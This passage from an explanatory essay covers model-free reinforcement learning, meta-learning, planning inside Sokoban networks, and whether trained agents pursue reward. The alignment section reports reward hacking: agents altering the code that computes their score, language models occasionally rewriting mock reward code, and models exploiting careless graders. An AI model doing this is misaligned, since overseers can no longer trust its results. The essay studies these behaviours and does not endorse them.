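The half-hungry person did better after practising at a third level of hunger. Training on more game levels similarly helps agents play new ones. In 2018, OpenAI researchers trained agents on fixed sets of *CoinRun* levels and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. In *Procgen*, a 2019 collection of 16 games with automatically generated levels, agents sometimes needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap.

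Those figures come from networks that are small by current standards, so they are a poor guide to how many levels an agent needs today. The more lasting finding is that extra experience on the same levels is a poor substitute for new levels. This fits more recent work by Blüml and colleagues, in which Atari agents failed at easier games despite long training on unvarying ones.

Varied training helps an agent mainly with the things that varied. Agents trained on varied *CoinRun* levels learned to handle new obstacles, but not to pursue a coin that had moved. Similarly, a person who practised in ten thousand differently furnished houses, and was hungry in all of them, would learn to find the kitchen in a new house but not what to do when full.

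### Habits that look like planning

Besides a goal or need, it can be useful to add the result of the agent's last choice to the input. This can make a model-free learner look like a planner. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed this in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* with a simplified version of the *two-step task*, which has the same basic structure as the game with spaceships and planets.

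Ship A flies to planet *a* 80% of the time and to planet *b* otherwise, while ship B does the reverse. One planet has treasure on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the planets swap these odds every 50 trials. Suppose a player takes ship A, lands on planet *b* and finds treasure. An ordinary model-free learner takes ship A again, because that choice led to treasure. A planner switches to ship B, which is more likely to return to planet *b*. Researchers treat this switch after an unusual flight as a sign of planning.

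Akam and colleagues then simulated a model-free learner whose input included which planet it had last visited and whether it had found treasure there. The learner stored a value for each ship in each of these four situations.

| Last result | Ship it learns to take |
|---|---|
| Treasure on *a* | A |
| No treasure on *a* | B |
| Treasure on *b* | B |
| No treasure on *b* | A |

This learner also takes ship B after finding treasure on planet *b*, whichever ship took it there. It doesn't predict where the ship will go, and its values don't have to change when the planets swap. The last result indicates the better planet 80% of the time, so the learner finds treasure on about 60% of trials. That is slightly more than the 59.4% an ordinary model-free learner achieved with its best settings, but less than the planner's 64.9%. A more complex learner that inferred the better planet from several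 recent results did about as well as the planner.

Akam and colleagues compare such strategies to those of a commuter who has learned one route for rush hour and another for the rest of the day. The commuter may once have worked out the routes by planning but now only has to recognise which situation applies. These *sophisticated habits* are fixed responses to a richer description of the situation.

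Several tests can still distinguish these learners from a planner. The simplest checks whether results from before the last trial affect the current choice. They affect a planner's choice because it updates its estimate of each planet gradually, whereas the learner in the table uses only the latest result. This test would not distinguish the more elaborate learner, which also combines several results. For that, researchers can fit a model of each strategy to the choices and see which predicts them better. This method worked on simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but the differences were small, and people typically complete only about 200 trials.

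A stronger test changes where the ships usually go. If ship A now usually flies to planet *b*, a planner can learn the new route and combine it with what it has learned about the planets. The learner in the table still takes ship A after finding treasure on *a*, and now usually ends up on *b*. It has to relearn its responses or receive an input that shows which ship currently goes where.

Limiting practice also helps, because an agent needs many trials to learn which past results predict the best choice. Akam and colleagues therefore doubt that sophisticated habits explain most of the apparent planning in people, who usually hear the rules in advance and play only briefly. They are more concerned about animals, which often train for much longer. Artificial agents can train for longer still. If training includes frequent changes to the ships' routes and the input reveals them, a model-free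 agent can learn to pass that test. A tester then needs to use a change the agent has not practised.

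## How model-free training can produce adaptation and planning

The argument that habits are brittle also depends on the agent not predicting the outcomes of its actions. But a network trained without a model may still track what has changed or predict where its actions will lead.

### Changing rooms with fixed weights

Suppose again that each door leads straight to a room. The right room has a snack on 60% of visits and the wrong room never has one. Before each visit, there is a 1% chance that a flatmate swaps the rooms.

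A network with no memory, whose input doesn't show where the reward is, may learn to go to the kitchen. Once training stops, it will keep going there, however often the kitchen is empty. If training continues, it has to unlearn the habit slowly each time the reward moves.

Now suppose the network has a memory, and its input on each visit includes the door it took last time and whether it found a snack. The same model-free algorithm trains it over a long series of visits with many swaps, and then the weights stay fixed. After the next swap, the network goes to the wrong room a few times and then tries the other one.

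Training favours this behaviour because it earns more snacks, and Bayes' rule gives the ideal number of failures. Just after finding a snack in the kitchen, the person can be 99% sure that the kitchen will be the right room next time. The chance of finding the kitchen empty is 0.4 if it is the right room and 1 if it is the wrong one, so each empty visit multiplies the odds in favour of the kitchen by 0.4. The table also allows for the chance of another swap before the next visit.

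| Empty kitchen visits in a row | Probability that the kitchen is the right room next time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 39% |

The person should try the study after the fifth empty visit. If the flatmate swapped the rooms ten times as often, three empty visits would be enough. If the input showed where the snack was, a network trained with that input could change rooms without any empty visits.

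The network may not be calculating any probabilities, however. A simple rule would lead to the same choices: go to the room that last had a snack, and after five empty visits in a row, alternate between the rooms until a snack turns up. Adapting to a swap is therefore weak evidence that a network contains a model of the house. (Whether such a network pursues reward is a separate question.)

### Learning how to learn

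In *meta-reinforcement learning*, a slow learning process produces a fast one. The slow process adjusts a network's weights over many tasks. The fast process changes the network's memory within a single task, while the weights stay fixed.

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent networks on a series of related tasks, with inputs that included the last action and its reward. They trained most of the networks with A2C, a version of A3C that runs a single copy of the agent.

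In one experiment, a network with 48 memory units chose between two arms, like the levers of two slot machines, for 100 turns per game. Each arm had its own chance of paying out, which changed from game to game. After training the network on 20,000 games, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on new ones. It lost less reward to bad choices than two standard algorithms designed for such problems, though more than the optimal method. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they reflect what this training can achieve more than its typical performance. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, it did no better than chance.

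How the network learned depended on the games it had trained on. Networks trained on games in which the two arms' chances of reward always added up to 1 did better than other networks in such games, because each result gave information about both arms, but they did worse when the arms were unrelated.

Another game lasted five turns and had eleven arms. One arm gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The last gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm gave 5. A random choice among the other ten arms would give 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the informative arm. The trained network had learned to give up some immediate reward for information. It chose the informative arm first and the best arm on the remaining four turns, for an average total of 20.55.

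In a third experiment, the arms' chances of reward changed during the game, quickly in some games and slowly in others. The network gave more weight to recent results when the chances were changing quickly, which a fixed rule about five empty visits could not do. It lost less reward than a simple learner with the best fixed learning rate.

A network can also learn about things it never saw in training. In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, before moving on to a new pair. After long practice, they chose correctly from the second turn with each pair. Wang and colleagues recreated the task with photographs, and successful networks did the same with images they had not seen in training. With the better of two designs, only 43% of training runs reached this level.

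### Inferring the value of the other option

A stored value normally changes only when the agent tries the option again. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, monkeys looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side earned juice at any time, and the rewarded side occasionally switched. After a monkey found that one side had changed, its dopamine response to the other side also changed before it had tried that side again.

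Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on the same task and found the same pattern in its prediction errors. In the house, the equivalent would be an empty kitchen immediately raising the value of the study. The network had trained on many such swaps, so its memory could track which side was currently good, and its value output used that information.

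They propose that the brain works in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex and activity there then producing much faster learning. In one of their simulations, the learning rate for the network's weights was 0.00005, while the trained network adjusted its choices at a rate thousands of times higher. If the theory is right, model-free training could produce some of the flexible behaviour that psychologists attribute to a separate model-based system. The simulations reproduced broad patterns in the animal data, but the researchers did not try to fit those data in detail, so other explanations remain possible.

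### The two-step task

In 2016, Wang and colleagues also trained a network on the two-step task, the game with spaceships and planets. In their version, ship A flew to planet *a* 75% of the time and ship B flew to planet *b* 75% of the time. In each game of ten trials, one planet had treasure on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. The ship that usually flew to the richer planet therefore found treasure on $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$ of trials, and the other ship on 30%.

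With its weights frozen, the network trained by A2C switched ships after finding treasure on an unusual flight. A planner would also switch, whereas an ordinary model-free learner would stay with the same ship. Without reward in its input, the network again did no better than chance.

But a network can produce this pattern without predicting any flights. At the start of a game, each planet has a 50% chance of being the good one. Treasure on planet *b* is nine times as likely if *b* is the good planet, so finding treasure there once raises the probability that *b* is good to 90%, whichever ship made the trip. The network then only has to have learned to tend to take ship B when *b* seems good. The ships' usual destinations were the same in every game, so training could build that tendency into the weights.

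This would be a sophisticated habit, and Wang and colleagues suspected in 2016 that their network worked this way. In 2018 they tested a similar network more closely and found that results from several trials back affected its choices in a pattern that ruled out one model-free explanation. The network's prediction errors also closely matched those of a model-based learner and were unrelated to those of a model-free one. But a habit that depends on a belief built up over several trials should produce much the same results. Changing the ships' usual routes would be a better test.

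Similar training can also produce behavior that is less like planning. In *Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the planets had a 10% chance of swapping their odds on every trial. A model fitted to the network's choices suggested that the network mixed model-free and model-based strategies.

### Beliefs about which task it is

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that the memory of such a network holds beliefs about which of its training tasks it is currently facing. Let $b(i)$ be the probability that the current task is $i$. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $x$ and reward $r$, an ideal agent in a fully visible task would update its belief like this:

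$$b_{\text{new}}(i) \propto p(x, r \mid a, i)\, b(i)$$

The agent multiplies each task's probability by how likely the latest result would be under that task, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the house, the tasks are "snack in the kitchen" and "snack in the study". The calculation for the five empty visits follows this rule, with an extra step for swaps.

To test their idea that memory serves to identify the task, Alver and Precup compared two agents. One kept its memory between attempts at a task. The other lost its memory after each attempt, but from the second attempt on, its input showed which task it was in. If the idea was right, the two should behave alike. In a game where one of two arms always gave 1 point and the other gave nothing, both agents guessed on the first of ten turns and then chose correctly, averaging 9.5 points. In a corridor with a goal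 at one end, both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second.

The match shows that knowing the current task is enough to produce this behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the first agent's memory contains, because any good learner would behave this way in tasks this simple.

The account helps explain several failures that other researchers had found. A simulated ant trained to run forward but not backward could not adapt when it had to run backward. Similar agents did poorly on Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, when the test tasks differed from the training tasks. They also struggled when rewards were rare, because they had little evidence of which task they were in. In Alchemy, a complicated game whose hidden rules change from one episode to the next, a memory-based agent performed about as well as random choice unless its training input identified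 the task.

Suppose the flatmate starts to leave the snack in the bathroom. The network from the first example can adapt when the snack moves between the kitchen and the study, but it has learned that a snack missing from the kitchen must be in the study. After five visits to the kitchen without finding the snack, it tries the study, finds nothing, and returns to the kitchen. It could go back and forth like this indefinitely, because none of its training tasks included a snack in the bathroom.

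The network also loses what it has learned within a task when its memory is cleared, which researchers usually do when a new task begins. An agent that returns to an old task then has to explore it again. Ritter and colleagues added a store that saved the memory's contents at the end of each game, along with a handwritten character that identified the game. When another drawing of the same character appeared, the network retrieved those contents and started from what it had learned earlier. With its weights frozen, it lost less reward each time a game came back, while a network without the store did not improve.

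### Training on billions of tasks

Training an agent on many more tasks can make fewer changes unfamiliar to it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained this way. AdA moved around simulated three-dimensional worlds in which objects could combine, disappear or turn into other objects according to rules that were often hidden. In one task, it had to find out which objects combined usefully, and a wrong combination led to a dead end.

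The researchers drew AdA's training tasks from a pool of 25 billion. During training, AdA had up to six attempts at a task and kept its memory when the world reset between attempts. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On over 80% of these tasks, its scores improved with more attempts.

AdA improved about as quickly as human players on 30 further tasks that the researchers designed by hand. It failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation was extremely rare in training, so the failure fits Alver and Precup's account.

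The agent's memory and its training tasks both affected how well it adapted. A plain recurrent network could not adapt in these worlds, but one with access to particular moments in its past recovered most of the performance of the best design. Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked far better than choosing them at random. A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for a larger network.

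However, AdA is not a pure example of model-free training. Its training algorithm, Muesli, also learns to predict rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead, and the team calls it model-based. AdA also receives the current goal and its most recent reward as input. The rules of each task stayed the same across all attempts, so the tests show that AdA can learn a new task quickly, but not that it would give up a solution that had stopped working.

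This kind of training is also slow. According to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which introduced simpler grid worlds for similar research, one AdA training run takes five weeks.

*METTA* (2026) describes an agent that extends the approach and does much better than earlier ones on two harder versions of Meta-World, with success rates up to about 40 percentage points higher on families of tasks absent from training. A plot of its memory shows new tasks near related training tasks, so the agent may handle a new task partly by treating it as a variation on familiar ones. Generalisation has therefore improved since Alver and Precup listed its failures, but similarity to the training tasks probably still matters.

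Language models can learn in this way too. Earlier studies found that, without special training, leading models often explored inconsistently even in simple multi-armed bandit games. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning over repeated episodes. In environments it had never seen, the model learned from its own attempts as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

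### Reading and editing plans in Sokoban

All of these tests measure behaviour, so they can't easily distinguish planning from a very good habit. Bush and colleagues instead looked inside their Sokoban network. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose what to do.

The network plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square.

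The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. One predicted whether the player would later step onto a given square and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square and in which direction. Using only the network's 32 numbers for that square, the probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself. Together, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

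A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box could take either kind of path to its target. The network normally chose the short path. The researchers changed its internal activity to represent a plan that avoided the short path and started along the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

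| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same, with random edits | Box takes the long path | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

When the researchers gave the network extra computation by making the player wait for five steps at the start, the plans they read from the network also became better predictions of what it later did. During training, waiting began to help the network solve more levels at about the same time as these plans became readable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which studied the same type of network, reports that showing it the first board ten times before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7%. It also traced the plans to particular parts of the network that represent moves in each direction, some for the next few steps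 and others for much later.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its actions. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker and comes mostly from examples in which it dropped a blocked route or sent a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a non-recurrent network playing Sokoban and in a recurrent network playing a small version of *Pac-Man*. They leave open whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary tasks.

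### Foraging in a larger world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a less puzzle-like setting. They used PPO to train recurrent agents to survive on a 96-by-96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. Each agent saw only the 9-by-11 area around it. It received a reward of 0.5 per step while its health, food, water and energy were all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that fell below half.

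The researchers then put the agents in new arenas with their weights frozen. The agents first explored in widening loops and later took direct routes back to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had been recently and had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without recurrent memory did much worse.

The researchers could also use an agent's memory to estimate its position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They describe this as evidence of implicit planning, but it is much weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. An agent that follows a regular loop has a predictable future position even if it never compares possible routes. The researchers also did not edit the predicted positions to see whether the agent would change course.

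These agents were also trained to report their own position. In agents trained without this objective, the researchers could no longer read past or future positions from memory better than chance. Those agents also did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. PPO's reward signal alone therefore did not produce the main evidence for planning. The experiment does show that a recurrent agent can remember where food is and act on several needs at once, but those needs were part of its input, as hunger is for the person in the hall.

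### Planning a route to an unwanted snack

Finding a route to an outcome is a different ability from noticing that the outcome is no longer worth having, so the Sokoban results don't show that enough model-free training eliminates brittleness.

In Sokoban, training always rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets. Suppose one target became worthless but looked the same. The network's weights are fixed and its input shows the board but no rewards, so it couldn't detect the change. It would keep planning efficient routes to that target. Similarly, a person who planned this way would notice that the kitchen door was locked and go round through the study to get a snack they no longer wanted.

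Adding rewards to the input would let the network respond to them, but training would also have to make them useful. If every level rewarded the same thing, the network could ignore recent rewards without performing worse, just as PPO learned to ignore the signal in the T-Maze.

The networks with memory did learn to use recent rewards, because what earned a reward kept changing during training. The table compares what changed in each group of experiments.

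| Experiments | What changed | What the network could observe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms and two-step task | Which choice or planet paid | Its recent rewards | Adapted to the kinds of change it had trained on |
| AdA | Objects, rules and goals | The goal, its recent rewards and some of the rules | Improved with practice on over 80% of new tasks |
| Sokoban | Walls, boxes and targets | The board | Formed new plans |
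| Foraging | The arena, the food supply and the agent's needs | Its surroundings and its needs | Returned to places where it had found food |

None of these experiments made a familiar outcome worthless in one place and then tested, without feedback, whether the network still planned to reach it from somewhere else. The two-target task comes closest, because the value of one target changed after experience with the other. But the network had practised that swap many times and didn't need to plan a route.

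A version of Sokoban with red and blue boxes could test adaptation and planning together. Suppose the network's input includes its recent rewards, and each colour's value varies between training levels but is always positive. In the test, the network first pushes a red box onto a target right beside it and loses points for the first time. It then starts a new level with its memory intact and its rewards hidden, and the researchers read its plan before it moves. If the plan still includes the red boxes, the network can find routes but has not applied what it learned about the boxes' value. If the plan leaves them out, that would be much better evidence of look-ahead than any result so far, because the network would have combined a route it had just worked out with a kind of loss it never experienced in training.

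## Whether trained agents pursue reward or repeat what was rewarded

If a Sokoban network dropped the red boxes from its plan, we would know that it looks ahead, but not whether it pursues boxes on targets or the reward that boxes used to bring. AI alignment researchers disagree about which to expect, and the two carry different risks. An agent that pursues reward itself may try to get it without doing the task, for example by changing the program that calculates its score. An agent that repeats what earned reward has no reason to do this, but it may continue the old task after it has become useless or harmful.

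### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour but usually does not become what the agent seeks. The argument covers model-free methods that train a policy directly, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without any internal representation of reward.

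The argument has four steps.

1. Reward affects a policy only by setting the size and direction of its updates.
2. Those updates make certain actions more likely in certain situations.
3. What the network learns from them mostly concerns the task, because the task is what it was dealing with when the reward came.
4. The trained agent therefore does not choose reward over the task.

The first two steps follow from the policy update, in which reward changes the weights but is not an input to the policy. People disagree about the third step.

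Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later works out what the button does, its training still hasn't strengthened any tendency to press buttons. If it cares about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

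One objection is that training favours whichever agents earn the most reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training equally favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns just as much as one that seeks reward. This is how goal misgeneralisation arises. Since both agents earn the same amount, the example shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely.

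Another objection relies on proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms always find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs require an agent to explore far more than any real agent does. SpireZero, for example, ignored a useful card for 200 million decisions.

### When training produces a learner

Other alignment writers reply that a trained system can work very differently from the method that trained it. PPO has no model of a house, but it can train a network with memory that switches rooms after finding one empty a few times, even though its weights stay fixed. These writers see the network as an inner learner that does pursue reward.

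They also point to evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who can. Turner uses evolution to support the opposite side, because it selected for having descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible. The two points are compatible, since a process without foresight can produce planners who may want something other than what it selected for.

It is hard to say whether the network with memory is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the snack and the reward always came together in training. Suppose an engineer alters the network's input to indicate a reward in the study while the snack is in the kitchen. If the network has no other information, it will go to the study, so it follows the reward signal rather than the snack. If it can also see the snack, it might follow either, and its training gives no reason to expect one over the other. Turner's third step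 is therefore much weaker for agents that receive their reward as an input.

Turner accepts that varied training could have a similar effect. If an agent trains equally on 100 kinds of task, looking for rubbish helps in 1% of its episodes, while working out what the grader wants could help in all of them. But following instructions carefully could also help in all of them, so variety alone does not determine which tendency the agent learns. Turner also did not analyse agents that begin as language models, whose training text already includes a lot about rewards and graders.

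There is some evidence of reward-seeking in such models. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks where the models could get the reward without doing the task. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. This is the kind of choice Turner's definition describes, but it was too rare to count as reliable. Developers still have a reason to protect the reward code, since a model that makes many attempts will sometimes do rare things.

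### Habit, prediction and chosen goals

Some alignment writers distinguish three ways in which behaviour can be directed at a goal.

| Level | How the agent chooses | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It does what training strengthened. A critic may have helped with the training. | Opens the fridge when passing it |
| Choice by predicted outcome | It predicts what each action leads to, and a critic scores the predictions. | Imagines the snack and the book, and picks the better one |
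| Planning from a chosen goal | It sets a goal, then works out the steps and smaller goals needed to reach it. | Decides to get a snack, finds the fridge empty, and plans a trip to the shop |

Turner's argument is most convincing for habits. An agent that chooses by predicted outcome relies on estimates of future reward, so it is closer to seeking reward. But it seeks what its critic assigns high value to, which may differ from what earns reward. In the *CoinRun* experiments, the critic assigned high value to being next to the end wall, whether or not the coin was there.

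Many language-model agents work at the third level from the start, because developers prompt them to write a plan for a stated goal. Breaking a task into smaller goals makes an agent more capable, but it also lets the agent find new ways around obstacles, including those people set deliberately.

The same writers suggest that a habit system may also, in effect, pursue reward if it generalises well enough and its input includes the current goal or need. This is plausible for changes that resemble its training, as with the person who practised both hungry and full, but unproven for other changes. Even an agent that always found the reward might not prefer it to the task.

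### Would the agent act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects, a definition that doesn't mention reward.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of finding the cheese is

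$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the ice should head left to end up on the right. If it would do so, it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

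Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, because it does not adapt when the effects of its actions change. The training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

The table applies both definitions to a person whose favourite snack has become worthless while the book is still worth a third.

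| System | Does it choose reward over the task? | Does it adapt to new consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge habit that no longer learns | No, it keeps fetching the worthless snack | No |
| Fridge habit that still learns | Not at first, but it switches to the book after eleven wasted trips | Yes, with the learning process included |
| Network with memory and fixed weights | Unclear if the task and the reward always came together | Yes, for the kinds of change it practised |
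| Planner that knows about the change | Depends on what it values | Yes |

Either definition can be applied fairly only if the agent knows about the change. A person who still expects to enjoy the snack isn't knowingly giving up reward by choosing it, and even a careful planner won't adapt to ice it hasn't noticed.

The distinction between a policy and its training matters for safety because companies often keep training systems after releasing them. If an engineer blocks a harmful way of earning reward, a fixed policy may keep trying the blocked method. Further training may reinforce another harmful method, even if no version of the policy was searching for one.

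### Language models that switch or persist

Reinforcement learning of language models is usually model-free, but this describes only how it updates the weights. Before this training starts, the model has learned a great deal about the world by predicting text. It can also read that the fridge is empty and use this at once, without first going to the fridge and finding no food. The second premise of the argument for brittleness, that only experienced prediction errors change behaviour, therefore doesn't hold for a language model within a conversation.

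Reinforcement learning might still make a language model ignore what it reads and repeat what usually works. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models they trained from scratch so they knew exactly what the models had learned beforehand.

The models played text puzzles. In one, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. With a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. With a changed chest, only the hammer works. A failed attempt looks the same in both cases. If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures with the key is

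$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If only one attempt remains, the key works with probability $0.8\,(1 - \pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the hammer is better once $\pi$ exceeds 0.44. The best strategy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer.

The models first learned to predict 9 million games by a player who switched tools with these probabilities. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained them with GRPO, rewarding them only for leaving the room in time.

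| Situation | Better tool | Probability of the hammer before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, 5% of chests changed | Key | 22% | 10% |
| Two failures, 5% of chests changed | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| One failure, 30% of chests changed | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

Training moved the models towards the better tool in each case, even though most successful games involved the key. This makes sense because GRPO compares attempts at the same puzzle, and when the chest has changed, only the attempts that use the hammer can win.

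But the models were less likely to learn to switch to the hammer when they rarely tried it to begin with. The researchers made switching rarer in the original games and did 210 further training runs. When 1 in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, the highest of these rates, the models learned to switch in 21 of 30 runs. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, they did not learn to switch in any of 90 runs, and training reduced the small probability they had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. In most runs, the models learned to switch either for all nine rules in the test or for none.

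Whether a run learned to switch depended on how many groups of attempts included at least one that switched and won. The chance of learning was one in ten if the original model's behaviour predicted about 10 such groups, one in two if it predicted about 35, and nine in ten if it predicted about 80.

This explains why large groups did badly. At the most frequent level of switching, 9 of 10 runs with groups of four learned to switch, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256 did, although both made 102,400 attempts. With groups of 256, those attempts cover only 400 puzzles, and only about 20 of those have a changed chest. The model can therefore learn to switch from only about 20 groups, however often it tries the hammer. Showing the same 400 puzzles eight times gave it more of these groups to learn from, and all 10 runs succeeded.

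The researchers compared 910 runs across 13 settings, varying factors such as learning rate and model size, to see whether the count of successful groups depended on their method. The number of successful groups a run needed changed across settings, but in every setting the count of successful groups predicted success better than the number of winning attempts or the number of different puzzles solved.

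These experiments support the view that reward strengthens what the agent already does, and show that this can be something quite general. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to try the other tool after repeated failures.

Learning a general tendency is useful when the tendency is good. A coding agent might learn to stop calling functions that no longer work, even in a library it never used in training. A bad tendency could spread in the same way. A model that learns to exploit careless graders on some tasks may also exploit them on tasks where it had never tried to.

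The largest of these models had 85 million parameters and handled only a simple game language, so the threshold of 35 groups won't carry over directly to commercial systems. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model, on single decisions. After one failure, it switched tools 95% of the time when the usual pairing was weak and 74% when the pairing was strong. It could not play whole games reliably enough to be trained.

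### Knowing the better action without taking it

A language model can have habits before any reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models play games with up to 20 slot-machine arms and 50 turns. The models' input listed their earlier choices and rewards.

When the researchers filled this history with repeated choices of one arm, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose that arm 96% of the time, even if it gave little reward. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time. The small model's behaviour resembles habits that grow through repetition alone. Schmied and colleagues attribute it to pretraining, in which a model learns to continue patterns in text.

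The larger model failed differently, trying about 65% of the arms in a ten-arm game and then sticking to the best one it had found. The researchers also asked it to calculate a standard exploration rule, which gives extra credit to rarely tried arms. It identified the correct arm in 87% of its calculations. But when the calculation was correct, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best arm it had already tried.

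Reinforcement learning weakened these habits. When the history contained ten or fewer repetitions, the smallest model chose the repeated arm 35% of the time, down from 70%, though it still chose it often after many repetitions. The model also tried more of the arms, and a bonus for untried arms raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

Gemma 2 is small and old by current standards, so these figures are a poor guide to what leading models do now. They do show that a model can reason correctly and still not act on that reasoning. Someone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning should therefore also check its actions.

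*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found similar persistence in Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and halfway through, the better option became the worse one. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that had been better every time. Centaur learned to imitate people's choices, so a model can persist in this way without having learned from reward.

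### Learning before the reward arrives

In experiments from 1929 onwards, the psychologists Hugh Blodgett and Edward Tolman let rats explore mazes without food. When food appeared later, the rats improved abruptly, so they must have learned about the maze beforehand. Tolman called this *latent learning*. It suggests that rats store both actions that earned reward and knowledge they can use for a new goal.

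In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the first phase, the models answered mathematics problems, and GRPO gave every answer an advantage of 1, whether right or wrong. In the second phase, only correct answers earned a reward.

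The first phase alone raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.4 to 12.9 percentage points. After both phases, the models scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models that had trained with rewards throughout.

This is weak evidence that the models learned something like a map. Tolman's rats used what they knew to reach food that had not been there before, while the models faced the same kind of problem in both phases. The first phase also favours shorter answers on average, because the training formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. If every answer had equal weight, giving them all an advantage of 1 would produce no change on average. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the models wrote their answers. One Llama model's score on primary-school problems rose from 23% to 64%, a suspiciously large improvement for learning without any information about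 which answers were right.

An experiment closer to the one with rats would let the model explore a set of tools without reward, then give it a new goal and test whether it uses what it found. This would also show whether a model could pick up abilities during training that don't show up in its rewards.

### A key that opens nothing

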